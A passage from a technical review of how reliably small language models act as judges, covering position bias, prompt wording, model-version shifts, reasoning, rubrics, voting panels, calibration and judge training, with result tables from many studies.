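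The position a judge favours can change with the task. Judges usually favour the first answer. Mikhailov and colleagues found this bias, though its effects varied by language and criterion, and in Yagubyan's test GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. But when GPT-4o-mini compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second in both orders on 273 pairs and the first in both orders on 27. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts were 794 and 1. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

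Flip rates also depend on whether the judge can declare a tie. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases*, four judges had to pick a winner in 1,200 pairs of summaries, and their flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, both large models. If ties are allowed, a judge can call a close pair equal in both orders and count as consistent. It can also declare a tie in one order and a winner in the other, which only some flip rates include.

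Pointwise judging doesn't completely avoid order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) points out that a judge with a rubric chooses from a list of possible scores, and reports that the order of that list affected the choices of six judges on four datasets.

### Order matters most when answers are close

Suppose a judge has no noise and a slope of 0.4, meaning its score rises 0.4 points for each one-point rise in the expert score, and that it adds 0.3 points to whichever answer it is shown first. If experts would score two answers three points apart, the judge's scores differ by 1.2 points before the order bonus, so it picks the better answer in either order. If experts would score them half a point apart, the difference is only 0.2 points, so whichever answer comes first wins. The same happens with any pair that experts would score less than 0.75 points apart.

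Shi and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Bellibatlu and colleagues, found this pattern in an early study of twelve judges and more than 100,000 verdicts. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran a newer test with 650 questions and two sets of answers. In the easy set, six models of very different ability each answered every question. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question, so they were much closer in quality. Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders. The table shows the share of pairs on which the two verdicts differed, including pairs the judge called a tie in only one order.

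| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Every judge, including the best one, was much less consistent on the hard set. Qwen3-4B was more consistent than GPT-5 Chat on both sets, so size isn't decisive here either. The human figures come from 20 graduate students on a sample of 50 questions. A different student judged each order of the answers, so these figures include disagreement between people.

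The models ran at their default temperatures, so the mismatches mix order effects with random sampling. Sampling alone can make a judge inconsistent on at most two-thirds of pairs, which is the rate for a judge that ignores order and chooses at random between "A", "B" and "tie". Qwen2.5-7B was inconsistent on 81.5% of the hard pairs and Mistral 7B on 76.5%, so order must have affected their verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of 57.3% is below the limit, so sampling could in principle explain all of it.

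Feng and colleagues also looked for contradictions across several answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They calculated the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking. For Llama 3.1 8B on the hard set, this was 8.9 of the 30 verdicts per question. Each pair with mismatched verdicts needs at least one change, which accounts for 15 × 0.573 = 8.6 of the 8.9. Few circular preferences remain once the order effects and noise within pairs are removed.

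Whether two answers are close depends on the judge. Most of Norman and colleagues' judges flipped their verdicts more often on *JudgeBench*, where the right and wrong answers look alike, than on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. They can usually tell which answer is correct, so the pairs are not close for them.

### The wording of the instructions

Two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words can get different verdicts. In *JudgeSense*, one prompt reads "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Another reads "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Training gives a model slightly different associations for "factually correct" and "accurate", and this can shift its probabilities enough to change an uncertain verdict.

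Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items from four tasks: checking facts, scoring the coherence of summaries, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses. Each judge judged each item twice under each of two wordings. The effect of rewording is the agreement between repeats of the same wording minus the agreement between the two wordings. The table gives both agreement figures for the first two tasks.

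| Judge | Facts (yes or no): same wording | Facts: reworded | Coherence (1 to 5): same wording | Coherence: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% | 100% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 85.2% | 72.8% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.0% | 88.8% | 78.0% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.6% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 70.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 95.6% | 99.8% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 95.2% | 99.2% | 77.2% |

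Llama 3.1 8B gave the same coherence scores whenever the prompt was repeated, but rewording the prompt changed a third of them. Qwen3-8B already disagreed with itself so often on repeated prompts that rewording lowered its agreement by only 17 points, compared with Llama's 33. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the drop when repeat agreement is below 90%. Among the remaining results, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on facts, 4.5 on the choice of response and 3.4 on the choice of passage. Larger Qwen 3 models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

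Much of the gap between coherence and the other tasks comes from coherence's five-point scale. If a rewording lowers a judge's estimate of a summary from 3.6 to 3.4, the rounded score drops from 4 to 3. On a yes-or-no task, a rewording can lower the probability of "yes" from 95% to 60%, but the judge still answers "yes" at temperature 0 and the test records no change. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the coherence scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss from rewording fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. A steady yes-or-no verdict may therefore mean that the judge is stable, or only that the format is too coarse to show that the judge has become much less sure.

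These results come from the second version of *JudgeSense*. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first, from April 2026, partly because the correct answer always came first in its pairwise tasks, so a judge that always chose the first answer looked accurate and perfectly stable. The new version shows every pair in both orders. It doesn't test any OpenAI models, but Yagubyan studied two and found that switching between equivalent prompts changed the majority verdict in about a quarter of cases. Each majority came from fifty runs, so random sampling can explain only the changes where the runs were almost evenly split.

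Instructions that change the judge's role can have larger effects. Laddha and colleagues tried six roles on their right-or-wrong task. The table shows some judges' accuracy with no role and with two of the six, lenient and strict.

| Judge | Reply | No role | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One word | 86.8% | 76.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning | 83.7% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
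| Phi-4-mini | One word | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoning | 87.6% | 86.5% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | One word | 87.6% | 89.7% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | One word | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |

Each of the two largest drops appears with only one reply format, so testing a single format would have missed one of them. The lenient role hurts Llama's verdicts only slightly when Llama reasons, and the strict role hurts Phi-4-mini's only slightly when it replies with one word. Qwen3-4B's one-word verdicts improved under all six roles, including the opposite lenient and strict roles, so the extra instructions may have helped for some reason unrelated to strictness.

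The change in a judge's accuracy gives only a minimum for the number of verdicts that changed. Llama's ten-point drop means that at least 6,600 of its 64,824 verdicts changed. Qwen3-14B's accuracy hardly changed, which suggests stable verdicts, but the model could also have corrected some wrong verdicts and made about as many correct ones wrong. Laddha and colleagues don't report how many individual verdicts changed.

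The effect of a prompt on one judge doesn't predict its effect on another, even for larger models. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested four judges of 27 to 72 billion parameters on texts in 27 languages. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 on the same texts. Anyone who replaces the judge therefore has to test the prompt again.

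### A new version of the model

Developers release new versions of language models every few months, and a pipeline may start using one with no change to its prompts or pass marks. The new version has different weights, so every tendency described so far can change. In Sunkavalli's study, one update moved a judge's average essay mark by 133 points out of 1,000. Agreement with human marks also changed in four of five updates, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change severity but not agreement.

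*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a more damaging case. Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, which are somewhat above the size limit for a small judge, scored the same proposals, and the pipeline selected the top 30%. Switching from 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the selected proposals. Version 3.2 gave 93% of all the proposals the same score, so at most 7% could score higher, and at least 23 of every 30 selected proposals had to come from the tied group. Choosing at random would have replaced about 70% of the original selection, so the new judge's choices were not far from random.

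A developer can catch such a change by keeping a fixed set of answers, ideally with expert marks, and scoring them with both versions using the same prompt. Running the old version twice shows how much of the difference is ordinary variation. The developer has to compare the spread of the scores and the ranking of the answers as well as the average.

With a hosted model, this test can't separate the effects of new weights from those of changes in the provider's software, as Sunkavalli notes about the essay results. It also has to start before the update, because the provider may withdraw the old version.

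## How much do better prompts, longer reasoning and more votes help?

Letting a small judge reason before it gives a verdict usually helps more than any other method that needs no training. The main exception is when the prompt already contains the correct answer. Better prompts, extra votes and calibration each fix a narrower problem.

Under the error equation from the first section, a remedy helps a judge rank two good answers only if it raises the slope relative to the noise or reduces the weight the judge gives to irrelevant features. Changing only the offset can correct how harshly or leniently the judge scores, but not how it ranks answers.

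### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that replies with a single token has to reach its verdict in one pass through its network. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can build on earlier steps, for example by redoing a sum and then comparing the result with the candidate's. Reasoning can therefore raise the slope by helping the judge detect mistakes it would otherwise miss.

A little reasoning can be enough. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5-nano, the cheapest GPT-5 model, at four reasoning settings on their specialists' yes-or-no criteria. In the table, "bias" is the penalty for favouring one of the three models' reports over another's.

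| Reasoning setting | Average reply, in tokens | Macro-F1 | Bias | Macro-F1 minus bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 7 | 63.2 | 8.2 | 55.0 | $0.29 |
| Low | 141 | 75.4 | 1.8 | 73.6 | $0.48 |
| Medium | 479 | 76.4 | 3.7 | 72.7 | $0.95 |
| High | 1,309 | 76.9 | 5.0 | 71.9 | $2.11 |

The first 134 extra tokens raise macro-F1 by 12 points, and the next 1,168 add only 1.5. Longer reasoning also brings back some of the bias, mostly in favour of reports by OpenAI's o3, so the low setting has the best overall score. Wang and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning strengthens a judge's preference for answers from its own model family. More effort helped most in physics, in chemistry and on criteria about style, such as whether a report rounds every stock price to two decimal places, which a judge has to check price by price.

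Part of the 12-point gain makes up for GPT-5-nano's poor performance without reasoning. In that setting it scores 63.2, below the 67.9 that the older GPT-4.1-nano, which never reasons before answering, gets with a single token. Larger models gain less from reasoning. Going from minimal to low reasoning adds 3.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.1 for GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores slightly lower with reasoning (74.0) than without it (75.2).

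*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning with several other remedies in three small Qwen3 models. The models chose between a good and a rejected answer on RewardBench and saw every pair in both orders. The table shows accuracy averaged over the test's four categories (ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) and the computation each method needs relative to a plain verdict. Guessing would score 50%.

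| Method | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Computation, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 51.9% | 67.6% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Three runs combined | 53.8% | 68.1% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 56.4% | 71.8% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 52.9% | 71.2% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.7% | 70.9% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 62.0% | 77.9% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

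Reasoning adds about ten points at every model size. That is more than twice the gain from worked examples, for less than a quarter of the computation. But it doesn't make the smallest model usable. With reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B scores 46.6% on hard chat and 48.1% on safety, slightly worse than a coin toss.

The last column counts arithmetic operations, so it understates the expense and delay that reasoning adds for most users. Providers usually charge more for a token the model writes than for one it reads, and the model writes its tokens one at a time. In Wang and colleagues' test, reasoning raised the cost of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from $0.62 to $2.95 but its macro-F1 only from 76.4 to 77.5.

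Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge more consistent. It gave the same verdict when the two answers swapped places on 91.3% of pairs, compared with 83.4% without reasoning. When the prompt falsely claimed that 90% of people preferred one answer, reasoning raised consistency from 86.6% to 91.8%. It also raised consistency from 73.9% to 83.5% in a test with padded answers, but Jayarao and colleagues padded only the rejected answers, so a judge that disliked long answers would also have scored well.

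### When reasoning hurts

Laddha and colleagues tested 13 of their judges with reasoning and with one-word verdicts, giving them a reference answer in the prompt each time. One-word verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 on the three mathematics sets, while reasoning was more accurate for 8 of the 13 on the three general reasoning sets. They conclude that whether reasoning helps depends on the task and not on the judge's ability. But in their mathematics results, the five judges that gained from reasoning all have 3 billion parameters or fewer and the eight that lost accuracy all have 3 billion or more, which suggests that ability matters too.

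On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun questions, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy as a judge from 71.4% to 94.6%. Reasoning seems to have corrected a weakness in this model's one-word verdicts, though the cause of that weakness is unclear. Laddha and colleagues attribute the gain to the several steps such questions need, but the judge was given the correct option, and Qwen3-8B scored 93.8% on the same answers with one-word verdicts.

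The losses in mathematics are harder to explain. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school arithmetic problems, Phi-4 and the three largest Qwen3 judges each lost between 4 and 7 points when they reasoned, and all four ended up between 90.0% and 91.6%. Some judges follow the student's faulty steps, as Qwen2.5-3B did. But these four are good judges with nearly the same score, so their losses may instead have a shared external cause, such as wrong reference answers. A judge that reasons might detect the error in a reference, reject it and be marked wrong for a correct verdict, whereas a quick judge would match the reference. This is a guess, but reading a few dozen of the disputed answers would test it.

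To help, the reasoning has to be the judge's own. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested what happens when the judge also reads the reasoning of the model that wrote the answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered factual questions and got 35.6% right. Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of the answers when it saw them alone, and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 41.2%, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 56.2% to 40.6%. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 64.4%. Developers should remove the reasoning before they pass an answer to a small judge, unless the reasoning is itself being evaluated.

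### Rubrics, examples and separate questions

A rubric can raise the slope when the judge can apply a standard but doesn't know which one to use. Jayarao and colleagues found this on safety, the one category where rubrics beat reasoning. Their rubrics defined a proper refusal of a harmful request and penalised refusing a harmless one. The 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 95.3% with the rubric but only to 87.7% with reasoning. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 84.5% with the rubric and didn't improve with reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B, however, fell from 47.8% to 44.0%. A rubric can't supply missing skill, and in the reasoning category it lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 65.8% to 63.4%.

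Worked examples show the standard instead of describing it. Adding seven examples gained 4 to 5 points at each model size but took about eight times the computation, because the judge rereads all seven for every pair. Many providers let customers store the unchanging part of the prompt. Wang and colleagues estimate that this can cut the price to as little as a tenth when most of the cost comes from reading, so examples may be better value for money than Jayarao and colleagues' figures suggest.

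The judge can also write the rubric itself. Feng and colleagues think judges contradict themselves partly because they change their standard from one pair of answers to the next. When judges wrote criteria for each question and then applied them to its answers, the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. Both figures measure consistency, which can improve even if the judge's criteria are wrong.

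When a judge scores several criteria in one reply, its overall impression may affect every score, which researchers on human marking call the halo effect. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation between a judge's errors on different criteria. Asking about each of the five essay criteria in a separate call cut the typical correlation across the six cheap judges from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of them. This takes five calls per essay instead of one.

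### Swapping the answers

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik tested this rule, a five-criterion rubric, an instruction to reason step by step, and a combination of all three. The tests used 400 MT-Bench pairs, where people sometimes declared a tie, and about 200 LLMBar pairs, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. The table gives the judges' agreement with the human verdicts. None of the judges is small by the definition used here, though Gemini 2.5 Flash comes closest.

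| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Swapped | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Swapped | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |

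With the combined prompt, Flash agreed with people more often than any other judge and cost about a fifteenth as much as Claude Sonnet 4 with the same prompt. The rubric alone changed agreement on MT-Bench by at most about two points for any judge. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7 points on MT-Bench and 13 on LLMBar, and it didn't lower any judge's agreement on either test.

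Swapping lowered every judge's agreement on LLMBar because the benchmark has no ties, so any recorded tie counts as an error. Apart from random variation, swapping can turn a right verdict there into a tie but can't correct a wrong one. On MT-Bench, some of the new ties match human ties and earn credit.

If a coin toss settled the ties instead, the expected accuracy would be the average of the judge's accuracy in the two orders. A judge that is right on 80% of pairs in one order and 70% in the other would score 75%. Swapping therefore doesn't make a judge better at recognising the better answer, but it keeps position from favouring one system throughout a comparison and identifies the pairs on which the verdict depends on the order.

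Soumik also found that judges strongly prefer formatted text, although formatting is another irrelevant feature in the error equation. Four of the five judges chose a version with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. Soumik's preference score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for plain prose. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the combined prompt raised Claude's to 0.73. Removing the formatting before judging is safer than relying on the prompt.

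### Reading the score from the probabilities

Before a judge writes a score, it has already computed a probability for each possible one. The written number discards most of this information. Girrbach and colleagues keep it by taking the average of the scores, weighted by their probabilities:

**weighted score = sum of (score × probability of that score)**

Suppose a judge gives probability only to the scores 7, 8 and 9. For one answer, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, so the weighted score is 2.1 + 4.8 + 0.9 = 7.8. For another, they are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, so the weighted score is 0.7 + 4.8 + 2.7 = 8.2. At temperature 0, the judge would output 8 for both. The weighted score separates them, and a single run gives the same value as the average of very many random runs. This removes sampling noise and rounding but does not change the offset, the slope or the weight on irrelevant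 features.

Girrbach and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of answer pairs, breaking ties between written scores at random. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 74% to 80% on average and from 59% to 69% on *JudgeBench*. Llama 3.3 70B's average rose from 76% to 80%. When the judges scored 22 models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts, Phi-4's rank correlation with a ranking by GPT-5-mini rose from 0.38 to 0.42, and Llama's from 0.30 to 0.45. The method didn't bring individual scores closer to ratings by people or GPT-4. Phi-4's average correlation with those ratings was 0.59 with or without it.

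With Qwen3-14B, the method lowered average accuracy from 74% to 64%. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the drop to badly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is that Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so a score of 10 begins with the same token as a score of 1. A program that reads only the first token could then count the judge's highest score as its lowest. A scale that stops at 9 would avoid this problem. Girrbach and colleagues also asked the model whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score, which raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy to 78%.

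Both methods need access to the model's probabilities. Anyone running an open model has this access, but some commercial providers withhold it. Both methods also use the probabilities for the first token after the prompt, so the judge can't reason first. A developer has to choose between using these probabilities and letting the judge reason, or test a way of reading the probabilities after the reasoning ends.

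### More votes

Asking the same judge again reduces only the noise between runs, which accounted for 7.8% of the variation in scores in Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays. It doesn't reduce the differences in severity between judges, which accounted for 16.7%, or their disagreements over particular essays, which accounted for another 14.3%. At temperature 0, most of the noise disappears without repetition. In Jayarao and colleagues' test, three runs tripled the computation and added 0.5 to 1.9 points.

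A panel of different judges could do better if their mistakes differed. Suppose K judges are each wrong on a share ε of the answers, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Laddha and colleagues give the variance of the share of wrong votes as:

**variance = ε(1 − ε) / K × [1 + (K − 1) × ρ]**

Majority voting works best when the share of wrong votes varies little from answer to answer. If each judge is wrong on 20% of answers and the share of wrong votes rarely strays far from 20%, the majority is nearly always right. With independent errors, the variance of that share for nine judges is a ninth of what it is for one judge. With a correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors, it is 46%, the same as for 2.2 independent judges. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that adding judges can't reduce the variance to zero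 when errors are correlated. As the panel grows, the variance approaches ρ × ε(1 − ε), where ρ is the correlation and ε is each judge's error rate.

Laddha and colleagues tested all ten possible three-judge panels from their five best judges. The best panel scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone, and needed three times as many calls. If its members' errors had been independent, it would have scored about 97%. Some of the errors they share may come from the suspected faults in the HellaSwag verdicts, which voting cannot correct.

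*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same problem with more reliable labels. Nine judges from seven families, all well above the small size range except GPT-4o-mini, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39, the figure used above. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, so even complete agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks.

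The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and 67.5% for the average judge. On two further tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. A panel is still useful when there are no human labels to show which judge is best, because it protects against picking a poor one. Feng and colleagues found that panels also made verdicts up to 15% more consistent.

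Models share errors in expert subjects too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models answer multiple-choice questions, which tests answering rather than judging. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. A majority vote scored 84.3%, against 90.5% for the best model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

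### Debate

In a debate, judges read one another's arguments before they vote. Laddha and colleagues had three judges each give a verdict, then criticise the others' reasoning and revise their own for up to five rounds, stopping when all three agreed. If they never agreed, the majority decided.

Every debate scored lower than its best member did alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B, run at different temperatures, scored 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy. Three copies of Phi-4-mini scored 0.69 points lower than one copy. A mixed group of Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B scored 3.29 points lower than Qwen3-4B alone. When the copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at the start, a copy with the right verdict abandoned it in 35% to 40% of cases, typically after the other two had argued against it.

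Some of the mixed group's loss may come from its weaker members rather than from the debate. Comparing the final verdicts with a simple vote on the opening ones would separate these two effects. A right-or-wrong verdict also leaves little to discuss, and Laddha and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate helped on open-ended questions.

### Calibration on human-graded examples

Calibration corrects scores after the judge produces them. People and the judge score the same sample of work, and the differences show how to adjust the judge's other scores. The simplest version adds the average difference to every score, which removes the offset. Linear equating also stretches or shrinks the judge's scores to match the spread of the human scores, which changes the slope.

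Sunkavalli tried both on the Brazilian essays, which were marked out of 1,000, and tested them on essays not used for calibration. Without calibration, the judges' typical error was 191 points. Correcting the average reduced it to 167 with ten human-graded essays, 162 with thirty and 160 with a hundred. Linear equating with a hundred essays reduced it to 154. A more flexible method, which matches the whole distribution of scores, did worse, at 178, because a hundred essays were too few to estimate that distribution well.

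The effect of calibration is clearer with a pass mark. The judge was Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges, and the pass mark was 600.

| Share of all essays | Before calibration | After, with 100 graded essays |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the human score, fail on the judge's | 56% | 10% |
| Fail on the human score, pass on the judge's | 1% | 16% |
| Wrong side of the pass mark in total | 57% | 26% |

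Raising every score by a constant passed most of the essays that the judge had wrongly failed, but it also passed many weak essays. The remaining 26% comes from disagreement about particular essays, which no constant can remove. Some of this disagreement may be due to errors in the human scores. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve judges is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

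The correction also applies only to the version of the judge it was calibrated for. Updating from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have made the scores of an unchanged group of students appear to drop by 133 points. Calibrating each version separately on a hundred essays reduced the false drop to 0.1 points on average, though a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points in either direction.

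Developers can correct a pass rate in a similar way. Rearranging the formula from the section on leniency gives:

**true pass rate = (reported pass rate − (1 − Pc) × P+) / Pc**

Mistral 7B has a Pc of 0.70 and a P+ of 0.87, so a reported 75% becomes (0.75 − 0.26) / 0.70, or about 70%. This corrects the total but doesn't identify which answers the judge got wrong. It works only if the judge is equally reliable on every system's answers.

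Calibration can't help a judge choose between two good answers, because neither adding a constant nor stretching the scale changes their order. If a judge's scores rise by only 0.4 points for each point of real difference in quality, dividing them by 0.4 restores the real gaps but also multiplies the noise by 2.5.

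## Does training a small judge solve the problem?

Training can make a small judge much better at the kind of judging it was trained on, sometimes as good as a far larger model. The gain often shrinks or disappears when the questions, answers or scoring format change.

### How developers train a judge

The oldest method trains the judge on graded examples. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps. The developer collects questions, answers and verdicts, often with written reasons, puts them into the prompt format that the judge will use, and adjusts the model's weights until it tends to produce the recorded verdicts. JudgeLM (2023) learned this way from GPT-4's verdicts. Prometheus learned from GPT-4's feedback on thousands of scoring criteria, and Prometheus 2 followed in 2024. Judges trained on GPT-4's output learn its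 standard, including its mistakes.

A second method uses preference pairs. A reward model reads one answer and returns a number instead of text. In training, the developer shows it pairs in which people preferred one answer, and fits this equation:

**chance that people prefer A = logistic(score of A − score of B)**

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same idea to judges that write out their judgements. Each training pair contains one judgement with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict, and training makes the right one more likely relative to the other.

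To train a judge, reinforcement learning needs only the correct verdict for each task. The judge writes several judgements of the same answers, a program checks each verdict, and training makes the successful judgements more likely. *OpenReward* (2025) describes two judges trained this way. JudgeLRM is rewarded for both the right verdict and the right format, while J1's developers also turned questions without checkable answers into judging tasks with known verdicts. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) uses only written reasons that led to a correct verdict as graded examples, and adds a reward at the point where the judge states its choice. A weakness of rewarding only the verdict is that a judge choosing between two answers can earn the reward half the time by guessing.

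### Trained judges against their own base models

To measure what training adds, researchers have to compare a trained judge with the same model before training. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with four Qwen3 models in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The judges decided whether an answer met one criterion, and GPT-4o supplied the labels for training and testing. The two test sets cover general questions and science.

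The table shows accuracy on the general set, weighted by the importance of each criterion, and macro-F1 on the science set. "Written" means the judge wrote its verdict. "Probability" means the researchers took as the verdict whichever of "Yes" and "No" the judge gave the higher probability.

| Parameters | General: untrained, written | General: untrained, probability | General: trained, written | Science: untrained, written | Science: untrained, probability | Science: trained, written |
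|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 37.0 | 58.2 | 56.0 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 60.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.8 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 44.3 | 44.9 | 70.8 |
| 4 billion | 79.0 | 89.3 | 80.8 | 49.6 | 73.8 | 67.3 |
| 8 billion | 88.8 | 90.7 | 84.6 | 60.9 | 75.6 | 64.2 |

Training raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on general questions by 38 points, which put it ahead of the untrained 8-billion-parameter judge. But reading the untrained small model's probabilities instead of its written verdicts gave about two-thirds of that gain. Replies in the wrong format counted as errors, so the small judge probably improved partly by learning how to state a verdict. In five of the eight comparisons, the untrained model's probabilities were more accurate than the trained model's written verdicts.

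The 8-billion-parameter judge got worse at general questions after training, possibly because the training and test formats differed. In training, the judges received a whole rubric and produced a list of verdicts, but in the test they judged one criterion at a time.

Xie and colleagues also trained probes on the unchanged models, as in *Representation-as-a-Judge*. The probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 83.5 on the science set, compared with 70.8 for the fully trained judge. The same probe scored 74.1 on answers from two other model families. In a separate test, a probe trained on science criteria scored 71.8 on medical ones, compared with 78.2 for a probe trained on medicine. These probes therefore transferred much better than those in the earlier study, although they too were trained to match a language model rather than human experts. On 100 answers, a human reviewer's verdicts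 matched GPT-4o's on 90.9% of the criteria, again weighted by importance.

Reward models are among the strongest small trained judges. In their study of the judge JEV, Li and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Qwen3-8B. It chose the better answer in 94.0% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6. On the harder JudgeBench, it scored 71.1% and GPT-6 scored 93.1%. Norman and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B with no training as a judge and no reasoning, and it was right on about 81% of RewardBench pairs (estimated from its kappa) and 64.5% of JudgeBench pairs. The two studies used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but training seems to have added about 13 points on the ordinary preferences in RewardBench and about 7 points on JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct.

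A little reasoning can sometimes improve a judge as much as training does. Li and colleagues tested nine judges that developers had trained from Qwen3.8-27B to return probabilities in a single step. The judges scored between 85.2% and 89.0% on 4,850 judgements, compared with 83.5% for the untrained model used in the same way. With a low reasoning setting, the untrained model averaged about 88% across the three test sets. These models are roughly twice the size limit for a small judge, but a similar pattern appears at 4 billion parameters. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 87.7% on RewardBench for a 4-billion-parameter judge trained to use tools. Jayarao and colleagues' untrained Qwen3-4B scored 89.7% with reasoning, though the two studies may have scored the benchmark somewhat differently.

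Other results favour training more clearly. *FairJudge* (2026) reports that its trained judges, with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, agreed with human labels much better than general models of similar size across three benchmarks. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), which used judges to provide feedback for training other models, a prompted GPT-OSS-120B generally did slightly better than a smaller trained Llama judge.

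### Does the judge learn to judge?

Huang and colleagues argue that training turns a general model into a classifier for one task. They tested four early judges, including JudgeLM and Prometheus, on one another's test sets. Prometheus was trained to score single answers, and on its own test its scores correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's labels. On JudgeLM's test, which required choosing between two answers, it was right only 25% of the time. Scoring the two answers separately and comparing the scores raised this to 54%, so the unfamiliar format caused much of the failure.

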